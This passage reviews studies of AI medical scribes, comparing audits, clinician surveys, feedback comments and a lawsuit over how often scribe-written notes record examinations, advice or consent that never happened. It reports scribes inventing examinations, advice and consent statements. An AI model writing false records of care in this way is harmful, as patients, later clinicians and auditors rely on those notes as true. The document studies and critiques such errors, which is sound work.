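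A classification scheme can also make this error look minor. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested six products on four simulated primary-care encounters, using recordings from the website of Canada's certification examination in family medicine. The products wrote notes in the common SOAP format, which has sections for subjective information (what the patient reports), objective information (what the clinician observes or measures), assessment and plan. Three products put information in the wrong section. The paper's example is text in the objective section of a note on an encounter that had no physical examination.

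Fox and colleagues found the same error in telephone visits, but Ha and colleagues classed it as a problem of structure. Two of the three products with structure errors still had their notes rated "excellent", the top rating, and Ha and colleagues described the excellent notes as free of hallucinations, meaning invented content. That description is defensible if the only question is whether the patient said the words, but a later reader takes anything in the objective section as something a clinician saw or measured. The study found the error in different products, but it does not report how many notes had it, so it gives no rate.

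### A Dutch test that found no inventions

The most favourable result comes from the Netherlands. In *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*, Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues (2026) played ten scripted hospital consultations to three products. The scripts included a talkative companion, an interruption by a nurse, an evasive patient and a regional dialect. Clinicians compared each section of the notes with a reference summary and rated the section from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Correctness had the highest mean score, 4.21. The paper's table of recurring errors lists hallucination as "Not observed".

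The entry is hard to interpret because the accompanying text lists hallucinations among the recurring error types. The researchers averaged ratings of whole sections instead of searching the notes sentence by sentence, as the Fox audit did, so a single false line in an otherwise good section might lower its rating only slightly. Ten consultations and three products also make only 30 notes. Even if a careful search had found no errors in them, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, assuming the notes were independent. The product versions date from December 2024, so the result does not describe current software.

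The scripts also gave the products little opportunity to invent an examination. Nine of the ten included one, so the software had real findings to report. Hoekman and colleagues advise clinicians to speak their findings aloud because the products work only from what people say. In the tenth script, the nurse's interruption ended a cancer consultation before the surgeon reached the examination, so any examination findings in the notes would have been false. The researchers did not score the examination section of the three notes for that visit.

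## Why published error rates differ

Published hallucination rates for AI summaries of medical text range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who report such studies. Part of the range comes from differences in the models and tasks studied. Two teams could also check the same notes with equal care and publish rates of 1.5% and 35%, because one reported the percentage of sentences that contained a hallucination and the other reported the percentage of notes.

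### Sentences, notes and errors

The 1.47% figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers worked at Tortus AI, and Fox and colleagues class the study as vendor-affiliated. The researchers had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, write notes from transcripts of mock British consultations. They tried 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts, on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They labelled 191 sentences that the transcript did not support as hallucinations. They judged 84 of these (44%) to be major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

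Clinicians sign whole notes, so they may care more about the share of notes with at least one hallucinated sentence. The notes averaged 28.9 sentences. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, a note of that length has about a 65% chance of containing none (0.9853^28.9), so about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The same calculation for major hallucinations gives 17%.

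This calculation assumes that a hallucination in one sentence makes another in the same note neither more nor less likely, which the data contradict. One set-up produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another, in which the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 54, which is 28% of the hallucinations from under 6% of the notes. Calculating that set-up's rate separately lowers the overall estimate from 35% to about 31%, and any further clustering within notes would lower it again. The 191 hallucinated sentences could be spread across as many as 191 notes (42% of the total) or fill as few as about seven (under 2%).

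The estimate of 31% to 35% is only loosely comparable with the 31.3% of notes in which the Fox audit found an error, even though both studies used mock consultations from the same collection. The audit's figure includes omissions, which Asgari and colleagues counted separately, and the audit tested newer commercial products.

The percentage of sentences containing errors falls when a scribe writes a longer note with the same number of errors. If one sentence in a 20-sentence note describes an examination that never happened, the error rate is 5%. If the scribe adds 20 accurate sentences, the rate drops to 2.5%.

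An error type's share of all errors can mislead even more. Fox and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Kernberg and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 made 23.6 errors per case, of which 10.5%, or about 2.5 per case, were additions. In the Fox audit, additions made up 29.3% of the findings, but there were only 0.3 of them per note. The audited scribes' count per note was roughly an eighth as high, even though the share was almost three times as large. The reviewers also worked differently, so even the counts per note are only loosely comparable.

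Results can be much closer when studies use the same unit. The Fox audit found an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in a clinic pilot at UC Davis. However, omissions made up 23.1% of the Fox audit's findings, compared with between 54% and 86% of errors in other published audits.

### How much proof a reviewer needs

A review standard is the rule a reviewer uses to decide whether a suspected error counts. Fox and colleagues measured how much this rule affected their own results. They took all 1,295 suspected errors that had reached the panel from 115 of their 565 notes and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a different instruction. The model, transcripts, notes and settings stayed the same.

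Under the strict instruction, which the audit used, the reviewer had to reject a candidate error if rejection was at all defensible. Under the lenient instruction, the reviewer had to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. "Strict" therefore refers to the proof needed to count an error, and doubtful cases are decided in the scribe's favor.

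| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction added 902 candidates to the 121 that Claude Opus 5 had upheld under the strict one, and removed none. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Depending on the model and instruction, an auditor could therefore report an error in about a quarter, half or nearly all of these notes, and describe the method accurately each time.

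There is no independent reference standard for judging which figure is closest to the truth. The lenient count includes quibbles, and the strict panel rejected some candidate errors that the clinicians checking the audit considered genuine.

Strictness affects some kinds of error more than others. Across the whole audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those involving fabricated content. It upheld only 8.0% of those where the note recorded history as an examination, and 4.5% of those where it recorded a plan or possibility as done or definite.

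A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers. To confirm that an examination was invented, the reviewer must rule out that the clinician examined the patient in silence, and must also decide whether the wording claims an examination at all. Plans can be ambiguous too, since "chest X-ray" could mean that the clinician considered one, ordered one or had the result. If reviewers are told to reject a suspected error whenever they can defend doing so, each of these doubts favors rejection. A strict audit is therefore especially likely to undercount records of care that did not occur.

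A low rate could also mean that the search proposed many poor candidates, but the lenient results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In each of the eleven categories with at least 20 sampled candidates, the lenient reviewer upheld between 63.0% and 94.3% of the sample. At the lowest of these rates, the reviewer would uphold about 140 of the audit's 225 examination candidates and about 350 of its 552 plan candidates. The panel upheld 18 and 25, respectively. The estimates include repeats and arguable cases, so they overstate the number of false statements of care, but the true numbers could still be well above the panel's.

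For text under the wrong heading, the panel upheld 4.3% of the candidate errors in the sample and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%, one of the largest differences between them. This category matters because it can include notes that falsely imply an examination, as in the test by Ha and colleagues.

The results of studies of physicians' notes depend on the same kind of choice, as Berdahl's team found when they scored symptom reviews with and without the stock sentence.

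### Whether a reviewer may infer an examination

A doctor may treat a patient's heartburn without saying "gastroesophageal reflux disease", yet the diagnosis belongs in the note. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that evaluators wrongly count such entries as hallucinations. The paper comes from the research group of Augnito, a clinical documentation vendor that benefits if evaluators accept more of what its software writes.

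In one study, a language model judged each claim in notes generated from 100 anonymised transcripts, using two sets of rules. Under the literal rules, it was to flag any claim that nobody had directly stated. The revised rules also allowed synonyms, standard summary phrases and inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and the model could consult medical reference databases. The mean hallucination rate fell from 35.2% under the literal rules to 9.1% under the revised ones, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The rate appears to be an average share of claims, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of notes that contain a hallucination.

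In this experiment the stricter, literal judge produced the higher error rate because it was strict about what a scribe may write. Strictness had the opposite effect in the Fox experiment, where the panel was strict about what a reviewer may count as an error. The panel also rejected candidate errors that were defensible inferences, so the 31.3% in its main result already excludes some inferences by scribes.

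The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% does not measure how much unspoken clinical content the notes contained. Part of the fall came from removing flags that few people would defend. The literal judge had flagged "lisinopril" because the transcript used the brand name Zestril, and "emesis" because the speakers said "vomiting". The researchers also changed several rules at once, and their totals do not separate corrected synonyms from accepted inferences.

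The revised rules still require the judge to flag a procedure or test that nobody mentioned, so an invented ECG remains an error. They are looser about general observations. In the worked example, the note describes a patient with stomach pain as "Alert, in no acute distress", which nobody said. The revised judge accepted this, and Vachhani and colleagues explain that it is a standard summary for a walking patient with normal vital signs. But the published transcript contains no vital signs, so accepting the phrase required assuming they were normal.

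Other researchers instruct the model not to infer at all. In *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), which tests how well leading models write clinical notes, the prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer, guess, add normal exam findings". If the dialogue contains nothing for a section, the model must write that it has no information.

There are good reasons to accept some normal findings that nobody said aloud. A clinician who sits opposite a patient for ten minutes sees whether the patient is alert and comfortable, but rarely says so. Readers understand "in no acute distress" as a general impression. Banning unspoken findings would also remove accurate records of silent examinations, and the clinician would have to type them back in or leave them out. Vachhani and colleagues add that if developers penalise valid inference, their models may write notes that match the transcript but are clinically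 incomplete.

These reasons are much weaker for findings that require a separate act. "Lungs clear" means both that the patient's lungs sound normal and that someone listened to them. Normal lungs might be a reasonable guess for a healthy adult with a mild cough, but the cough is no evidence that anyone used a stethoscope. If 95% of such patients have clear lungs, a scribe that added the phrase to every note would be right about the lungs 95% of the time even if no clinician ever listened to a chest, and it would be wrong for the patients who most needed the examination.

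A reviewer counting false statements of care should accept reasonable inferences about what the patient has, but not about what the clinician did. Symptoms are evidence for a diagnosis, but establishing that the clinician examined the patient, asked a question or gave advice requires a recording, a witness or some other record. Berdahl's team similarly counted only wording that implied a visible act. Rejecting inferences about the clinician's actions will flag some true sentences about examinations done silently, so the reviewer should mark flagged sentences as unsupported and call them false only with further evidence.

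### Comparisons with human notes

A clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to know whether its notes contain more errors than the notes they would replace. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI and physician notes for 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. The researchers all had ties to Suki AI, which makes the scribe they tested. Two reviewers, who did not know whether AI or a physician had written each note, read the notes with the recording and transcript available. The reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes (p = 0.01).

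The physicians who wrote the comparison notes had not been at the visits. They worked from the same audio and transcript as the software, which makes the test fair as a writing exercise but unlike ordinary practice. Physicians writing up their own visits can record a silent examination from memory, but they can also leave default-normal text in place for an examination they skipped, or list extra findings to support a bill. The 20% figure therefore does not estimate how often physicians normally record care that did not occur. The figure is also surprisingly high for specialists who could replay the recording, which suggests that the reviewers counted some ordinary inferences and misreadings as hallucinations.

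Bergman and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with the vendor whose product they evaluated, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 simulated consultations across five countries. The two error rates that Fox and colleagues quote from this preprint both describe the AI notes, though they can be mistaken for a comparison of software with clinicians. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, and clinicians reviewing without its help found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians probably missed some errors, and the automated reviewer probably flagged some things they considered acceptable. In a separate preprint led by Bergman, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so using clinicians as reviewers does not by itself provide a fixed standard.

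The comparison covering the most products came from a health system. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, using a modified Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) that rates ten aspects of a note from 1 to 5. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. According to HealthDay, the gap was widest in a case of acute low back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3.

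Some of the gap may come from speech recognition. According to NEJM Clinician, the five recordings included two with accented speakers, one with background noise and one in which both people wore masks. The Hospitalist reports that the gaps were wider in the visits with noise or masks.

The result can reverse when AI notes are compared with a different kind of human note. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* covers 49 encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa, where AI notes outperformed the notes clinicians had written by hand at the time, as part of their normal work. Reddy's clinicians instead wrote their notes from a recording for a study. Both results could be correct, but the South African one is more informative for a clinic whose doctors write brief notes by hand.

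General quality scores cannot show how often either kind of note records care that did not occur. In Reddy's study, the AI notes fell furthest behind on being thorough, organised and useful, and a scribe could score poorly on all three without inventing anything. Freedom from hallucination is one of the ten aspects scored, and it covers invented names and drugs as well as invented examinations. Palm and colleagues used another version of the same instrument. Their average scores were almost equal, at 4.25 out of 5 for the physicians' notes and 4.20 for the AI notes, despite the 11-point difference in hallucinations. The reviewers even preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%.

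The instrument's reliability is also in doubt. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes correlated at only 0.07. Palm and colleagues report high agreement, but their index measures how tightly the two scores cluster. If both reviewers give nearly every note a 4, the index will be high even if they disagree about which notes are better.

The scale is especially unsuitable for finding false statements of care because it adds the ratings together. Suppose a scribe invents a chest examination in an otherwise excellent note. If the raters give the note 1 for freedom from hallucination, 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, it scores 44 out of 50, slightly above the human notes in the back-pain case.

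## Reports from clinics that use scribes

A clinician who reads a scribe's draft after a real visit knows whether an examination took place in silence, which a transcript cannot show. Reports from clinics could therefore settle cases that reviewers of recordings have to leave open. But these reports depend on clinicians remembering the visit, reading the draft closely and reporting its errors.

### Physicians rating their own drafts

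Thirty-one physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an ambient scribe in July and August 2024, and it drafted 7,545 notes for them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Taylor, Jost and colleagues, reports that the physicians rated 356 of these drafts for four kinds of error. A hallucination was inaccurate information that nobody had discussed in the visit. An accidental inclusion was something discussed that the scribe recorded inaccurately or attributed to the wrong person. The other two were omissions and bias, which the survey defined as content that could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients.

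The physicians reported omissions in 64 drafts (18%), hallucinations in 41 (11.5%), accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3%) and bias in 4 (1.1%). They gave 242 drafts a perfect score, so the other 114 (32%) had at least one error that they thought mattered. That share is almost the same as the 31.3% of notes in the Fox audit, but this is probably a coincidence, because the physicians counted the errors they noticed and cared about instead of applying the audit's strict standard.

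The definition of a hallucination suits the question of whether care took place because it counts only information that is both inaccurate and undiscussed. It therefore excludes accurate records of examinations that the clinician performed without describing them aloud.

The 11.5% figure leaves out any drafts whose hallucinations the physicians overlooked. They typically began rating a draft about four hours after the recording ended, and for a quarter of the drafts, more than 21 hours after. By then a physician may have seen a full clinic of other patients, and a line such as "lungs clear" looks plausible whether or not anyone listened to the patient's lungs. Nobody checked the ratings against the recordings. If the physicians missed hallucinations in half of the drafts that contained them, the true share would be 23%.

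They may have been especially likely to miss false statements of care. Berdahl's observers found that physicians routinely signed notes listing examinations the observers had not seen them do. A physician used to such wording may not regard it as an error when a scribe supplies it, but is more likely to notice a wrong drug or an invented diagnosis.

The ratings from one specialty also suggest leniency. The ear, nose and throat physicians reported no errors in their 26 rated drafts, although physicians in that specialty changed a median of 34% of the words in the drafts with editing data. Much of this editing may have been stylistic, but if the physicians were adding findings they had not spoken aloud, they should have reported these as omissions under the survey's definition.

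Participation may also have biased the results. The physicians were early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the project team had requested, despite reminders. A physician might skip the survey because the draft was fine or because correcting it had used up the available time, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

### What a rating of harm leaves out

The physician rated the harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it, from 0 for negligible risk to 5 for serious and imminent harm. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. Taylor and colleagues list examples at every level. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and the physician rated this error 4. Another reported the results of an electrocardiogram as those of an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and the physician rated this 2. The physician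 gave a 0 to a draft in which the scribe inserted advice on substance abuse that the clinician had not given.

The rating of 0 may be right for this patient. If the patient does not misuse alcohol or drugs, a note that records advice nobody gave will not change their treatment. But a quality measure could still count the patient as advised. An improper medication dose, which a physician rated 4, would not affect that count.

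The harm from a false record of advice may also come late. If a patient drinks heavily but did not mention it, the next clinician may read that a colleague gave advice on substance abuse last month and spend the appointment on something else. A physician rating the draft a few hours after the visit has little reason to foresee this, and nobody is likely to trace the harm back to the note, because the only sign of trouble is the absence of a conversation.

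The scale allowed a higher rating, since a 0 meant negligible risk to the physician and the health system as well as to the patient. A physician worried about a payer's audit might have given the invented advice a 2 or a 3. A similar difficulty arose in the Fox audit, where two measures of seriousness gave conflicting results for invented advice, so the problem is not limited to one hospital's survey form.

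Errors rated 0 also seem to be left out of the published rates. All 41 reported hallucinations have ratings between 1 and 5, and the remaining 315 drafts appear in the row for severity 0 under the label "no concerns". If the physician classed the substance-abuse advice as a hallucination, which fits the definition, that draft is apparently among the 315. An error rated 0 doesn't lower the overall quality score either. A draft could earn one point for each of the four error types and lost a fifth of a point for each step of severity, so a draft with a paragraph of invented advice rated 0 could get full marks.

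The results include a combined total of 74 hallucinations and accidental inclusions, in at most 21% of the drafts. Physicians may have noticed more false statements of care than this, because the results do not give the number of errors rated 0, or fewer, because many of the 74 were other kinds of error, such as invented diagnoses and wrong timings.

A separate yes-or-no question about whether the draft says the physician did something they did not do would avoid most of this. Physicians could answer it regardless of the risk to the patient. It would add little time to a survey that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, though reading the draft carefully enough to answer would take longer.

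General ratings of accuracy have a similar weakness. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of the scribe Abridge at Hawaii Pacific Health, where 79 clinicians used it for more than 25,600 notes between December 2024 and February 2025. The clinicians rated the accuracy of 494 of their own notes on a five-point scale, with the absence of hallucinations given as the example of accuracy. They gave 428 notes (86.6%) one of the top two ratings and 23 (4.7%) one of the bottom two.

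Readers cannot calculate an error rate from those figures, because a clinician might give a 4 to a note with a clumsy sentence or to one with an invented examination that took a second to delete. Harvey and colleagues report that hallucinations and omissions occurred infrequently, and they acknowledge that clinicians who audit their own notes are prone to bias.

### A survey of Australian outpatient clinicians

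Asking clinicians about their experience over several months is easier than asking about each note, but the answers are harder to interpret. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial in the outpatient clinics of Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia. One hundred clinicians received a licence for the scribe, and 43 answered the staff survey. About 20 of the respondents (47%) reported hallucinations, and about four of those 20 (a fifth) said hallucinations occurred frequently.

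The invented content included smoking status, investigations, blood pressure, weight, medications, allergies and living arrangements. Some of these entries would be false statements of care, because a smoking status in a note normally implies that someone asked about it, and a blood pressure implies that someone measured it. Nobody compared the survey answers with recordings, so it is unclear how many entries were false and how many were correct details that did not come up in conversation.

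The 47% is a share of clinicians, which can be large even when very few notes are affected. The trial averaged 75 consultations per clinician. If each clinician had used the scribe exactly 75 times and noticed every hallucination, hallucinations in just 0.85% of notes would have been enough for 47% of them to see one (1 − 0.9915^75 = 0.47). At the UC Davis rate of 11.5%, almost all of them would have seen one. The Australian product may have hallucinated less often. But clinicians may have overlooked hallucinations or forgotten them by the time of the survey, and many had little chance to see any, because the median clinician used the scribe in only two consultations a week.

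Because 57 of the 100 clinicians did not reply, the share of all 100 who had seen a hallucination could be from 20% to 77%.

In the same survey, 88% of respondents said that the scribe produced a good-quality note. If everyone answered both questions, at least 15 of the roughly 20 clinicians who reported hallucinations also approved of the notes. Clinicians can reasonably approve of the notes if they find and delete an occasional hallucination, so a high approval rate is poor evidence that a scribe's notes record only care that occurred.

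One of the doctors interviewed had trouble checking drafts from memory. Of a long passage in a draft, the doctor said, "I don't know whether it actually happened or not happened", and so trusted what the scribe had written. Clinicians in that position cannot report a false statement because they no longer know it is false. The doctor added that checking everything could take as long as writing the note.

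A smaller part of the evaluation compared notes with transcripts instead of relying on the treating clinician's memory. Before the trial, the scribe ran silently in five clinics, and a senior clinician on the project team checked 18 of its notes this way. The notes averaged 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. If the ratings were whole numbers, the notes lost three points in total, so the reviewer marked down between one and three of them. The sample is too small to estimate how often the scribe's notes contain hallucinations.

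### Comments sent from the scribe's app

At the University of California, San Francisco, physicians could send comments on draft notes through the scribe's app. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed the 467 comments from 50,123 visits that physicians documented with Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. They removed 77 comments that did not concern safety and used software to sort the other 390 into groups with similar content.

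| Group | Comments | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | Misspelt drug names, wrong doses or plans |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | Poor wording, misspelt names |
| Documentation of discussions | 59 | Missing discussions of surgery, diagnoses or examination findings |
| Misattribution | 37 | Statements attributed to the wrong person |
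| Formatting and organisation | 34 | Examination findings placed in the history |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | Missing or disorganised information |
| History, assessment and plan | 28 | Missing diagnoses, issues in the plan that nobody had discussed |

No group is limited to comments about care that did not occur. The last group comes closest, but it also contains omissions, and an undiscussed issue in a plan may be a proposal for future care. A computer-written summary of the comments mentions fabricated details in several groups but gives no count, so comments about invented examinations could be spread across the table in unknown numbers.

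The counts also depend heavily on who chose to write. Of the 470 physicians, only 55 sent comments, and one of them sent 151, almost a third of the total. The sleep medicine group appears to reflect a single specialist's comments, and it remained when Dai and colleagues limited each physician to ten. They describe the comments as signals that safety problems exist and decline to estimate how common the problems are.

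Comments accompanied 0.93% of the visits, but this figure is clearly no guide to the error rate. If the UC Davis hallucination rate applied here, about 5,800 of the drafts would have contained a hallucination, and the 467 comments could have covered at most 8% of them. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two hospitals may have used different products. It does show that when a physician didn't comment, that is weak evidence that the draft was accurate, since a physician who deletes a false sentence and signs the note has solved the immediate problem and gains nothing by reporting it.

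Physicians may also have more reason to report missing care than invented care. If the draft leaves out a surgeon's explanation of the risks of an operation, the surgeon loses a record that could matter in a dispute. If the draft includes a risk that the surgeon forgot to mention, the error makes the consultation look more thorough. The table fits this explanation because it has a separate group for missing discussions but not for invented ones. However, other audits have also found more omissions than additions, so the scribe may simply have left out more than it made up.

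The hospital also surveyed users of several scribes, most from vendors other than Abridge, and received 428 responses from 279 physicians. Some described incorrect immunisation records, and others said a scribe had fabricated or misrepresented physical examination findings. Dai and colleagues do not say how many physicians reported either problem. If a note recorded a vaccine that nobody gave, the error could be serious because the patient might not be offered the vaccine later. The immunisation errors could also have been wrong dates or missing vaccines.

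### An invented neurological examination

Individual cases can't show how often an error occurs, but they can describe it in more detail than a survey category does. Avant, an Australian insurer that covers doctors against legal claims, asked people attending a webinar to share errors they had seen. Its *AI scribes in practice* (2025) quotes a doctor who replied that a scribe had "made up a whole neurological exam when I didn't perform one". The doctor suspected that the software had extrapolated from one or two neurological findings they had described aloud.

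The doctor is best placed to know whether the examination took place, and their account adds to the Fox audit, which found invented examinations in notes of remote consultations. The doctor does not say whether this visit was in person, but they described findings aloud, which suggests that it was. The account also suggests a different pattern, in which the scribe added the rest of an examination to one or two real findings. Such an error may be harder to spot because the note should have a neurological section and part of it is correct.

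Another attendee reported that a draft recorded "yes" for chest pain after the patient had said there was none. The mistake is dangerous, but the draft correctly implied that the doctor had asked.

The doctor and the product are unnamed, and Avant published the reply as a comment from its audience, with no sign that anyone had examined the note or the recording. The account is reasonable evidence that the error can happen, but it provides very little evidence of how often, because a single report is compatible with almost any error rate among the notes that the attendees had produced.

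The doctor caught the error, as had everyone else who described one. These reports therefore cannot include errors that clinicians missed when they signed the note. Such an error is more likely to come to light if the patient reads the note.

### The disputed record of consent at Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, says he found a false statement in this way. The statement was about his consent to being recorded, not his treatment, but like a record of advice that nobody gave, it allegedly documents something that did not happen. His proposed class action accuses Sharp of recording patients without their consent. It was filed in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025, according to Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*

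*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes a complaint that also alleges Abridge automatically inserted statements into medical charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when, according to the patient, neither had happened. Saucedo, a patient, says he learned of the recording only by reading the notes from an appointment in July 2025. He says that when he contacted the clinic, it apologised and acknowledged that it had recorded him.

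These are allegations, and the reported apology concerns the recording rather than the sentence about consent. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation, and Abridge did not respond to Sisson. Abridge's website advises clinicians to follow their organisation's rules on consent and suggests words for requesting it. According to the complaint, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients during the rollout, but this estimate is not a count of notes with a false statement about consent.

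If the notes did contain the sentence, the language model may not have written it, because organisations also supply stock wording for this purpose. The University of Calgary, for example, provides one sentence stating that the patient gave verbal consent to the AI scribe and another stating that the clinician reviewed and edited the final note. A clinician who adds both to every note documents a request for consent and a review whether or not either took place. The press accounts of the complaint do not make clear whether Sharp used similar wording.

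The recording might not settle the dispute. In the English clinics that Cresswell and colleagues observed, clinicians asked for consent before they started recording. If the practice at Sharp was the same, one would expect the recording to contain no request for consent whether or not the clinician asked, so the court may have to rely on what the people in the room remember.

The recording may also have been deleted. Sharp allegedly told Saucedo that his could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month, and Harvey and colleagues report that Abridge deleted the Hawaii recordings and transcripts after 30 days. Even while a recording exists, a patient may have no right to it. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (2026) describes one of the first US rulings on the question, in which a Washington judge decided that exam-room audio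 served administrative purposes and compared it to handwritten notes. A patient who disputes a note's account of an examination or advice would face the same obstacle.

Saucedo is seeking damages and an amendment to his medical records, and he wants Sharp to obtain proper consent before using the technology in future, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The case was still open in spring 2026, when two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, faced a similar class action over Abridge, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

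## How language models write care that the recording does not contain

A language model writes a note one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates what is likely to come next, given the transcript, its instructions and the text it has already written. The same calculation produces both true and false sentences. After the heading "Neck", for example, "supple" is a likely word in a clinical note whether or not anyone has examined the patient's neck.

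A language model can record care that did not occur for several reasons. It may have learned from clinicians' notes that contain findings nobody spoke aloud. The microphone misses whatever people do in silence. When the model has no information for part of the note, it may write something plausible instead of leaving that part blank. It may also fail to distinguish between what the speakers proposed, what they did and what they decided against. Experiments provide more direct evidence about silent actions and missing information than about the other two causes.

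Each cause needs a different remedy, but a finished note rarely shows which cause produced the error. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they audited. Most of the evidence about causes therefore comes from research systems, whose training notes and inputs can be inspected.

### Training notes that go beyond the conversation

Developers can train a model on visit transcripts paired with the notes for those visits. Training adjusts the model until its output resembles the notes. If a note records a chest examination that is not in the transcript, the model can match the note only by writing chest findings without evidence.

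*ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of this unsupported text from its 207 role-played visits with notes. The notes were originally marketing demonstrations, and their writers had added details for realism. In one entry, the conversation supported only nasal congestion from allergies, but the note also read "Denies ear pain, hearing loss, or discharge". In another, the conversation supported the absence of a murmur in the neck arteries, but the note also described a supple neck with no enlarged thyroid or lymph nodes. A model trained on such pairs could learn to expand one real finding into a full set of normal ones. The doctor who wrote to Avant about an invented neurological examination suspected this kind of expansion.

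Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked the unsupported passages, and the team deleted them, except for some small additions, such as "type II" after "diabetes", where a deletion would have damaged the note. Annotators could link 95% of the sentences in 20 of the cleaned notes to something in the transcript, compared with 84% in 163 notes from real family medicine visits. That leaves about ten sentences per real note without a source in the conversation, compared with two or three per cleaned note, though some of these were only headings.

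Notes from ordinary visits may have even less support in the recording. The real notes came from a collection that included a remote scribe service, and 17% of their sentences came from remarks the physician made to the scribe. A physician with no scribe listening would have no reason to make those remarks. The physical-examination sections of the real notes were also about three times as long as those of the cleaned notes, a larger relative difference than in any other section. The deletions probably explain part of this difference, but the visits also differed.

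In *PriMock57*, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) released the 57 mock British consultations that the Fox audit later replayed. The clinicians saw the actor patients remotely and wrote their own notes. One note, for a patient with hearing loss, has "Looks well, not in pain" under examination. The clinician probably formed the impression "Looks well" during the call and never said it aloud. The paper describes no step for removing such text, so a developer who trains a model on these notes, or scores one against them, treats the phrase as correct output for that recording.

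*Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020) used notes that trained annotators wrote for the scribe company Abridge from 6,862 recorded visits. The annotators marked the remarks that supported each sentence. They had not been in the room, so the training notes should leave out most findings that nobody said aloud. By contrast, Yim and colleagues list a Nuance collection of about 802,000 pairs of conversations and notes from real visits. The collection is private, so outsiders cannot check how much of its text lacked support or whether Nuance removed any of that text.

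A model trained on clean notes can still invent content. In *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization*, Chen and Hirschberg (2024) took a model that other researchers had trained on the cleaned ACI-BENCH notes and gave it 200 short dialogues, most about a single topic. Only 7 of the dialogues had a reference note about an examination or test results. The model wrote much longer notes than the reference notes and introduced medical terms absent from the dialogue, especially in the section for examinations and results.

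Unsupported text left in the training notes is unlikely to explain the inventions, because the annotators had already removed most of it. But 64 of the 67 training notes had a physical-examination section, so the model had seen almost no notes without one. If that is the cause, deleting false lines from training notes will do little unless the training set also includes visits where nobody examined the patient. Chen and Hirschberg did not test this directly by training the same model on different versions of the notes. Their measure is also crude, since it counts "influenza" as an invention when the speakers said "flu".

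Automatic scoring can also favor notes that record care the visit did not include. Developers often score a draft by its similarity to a reference note. As a simple baseline, Yim and colleagues found the training visit with the most similar medical content and returned that patient's note unchanged. The copied note's examination section scored 74.6 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. GPT-4 scored 71.8, and no other model scored higher than the copied note. On a measure that compares medical concepts, GPT-4 scored much higher than the copied note, 42.6 to 24.6.

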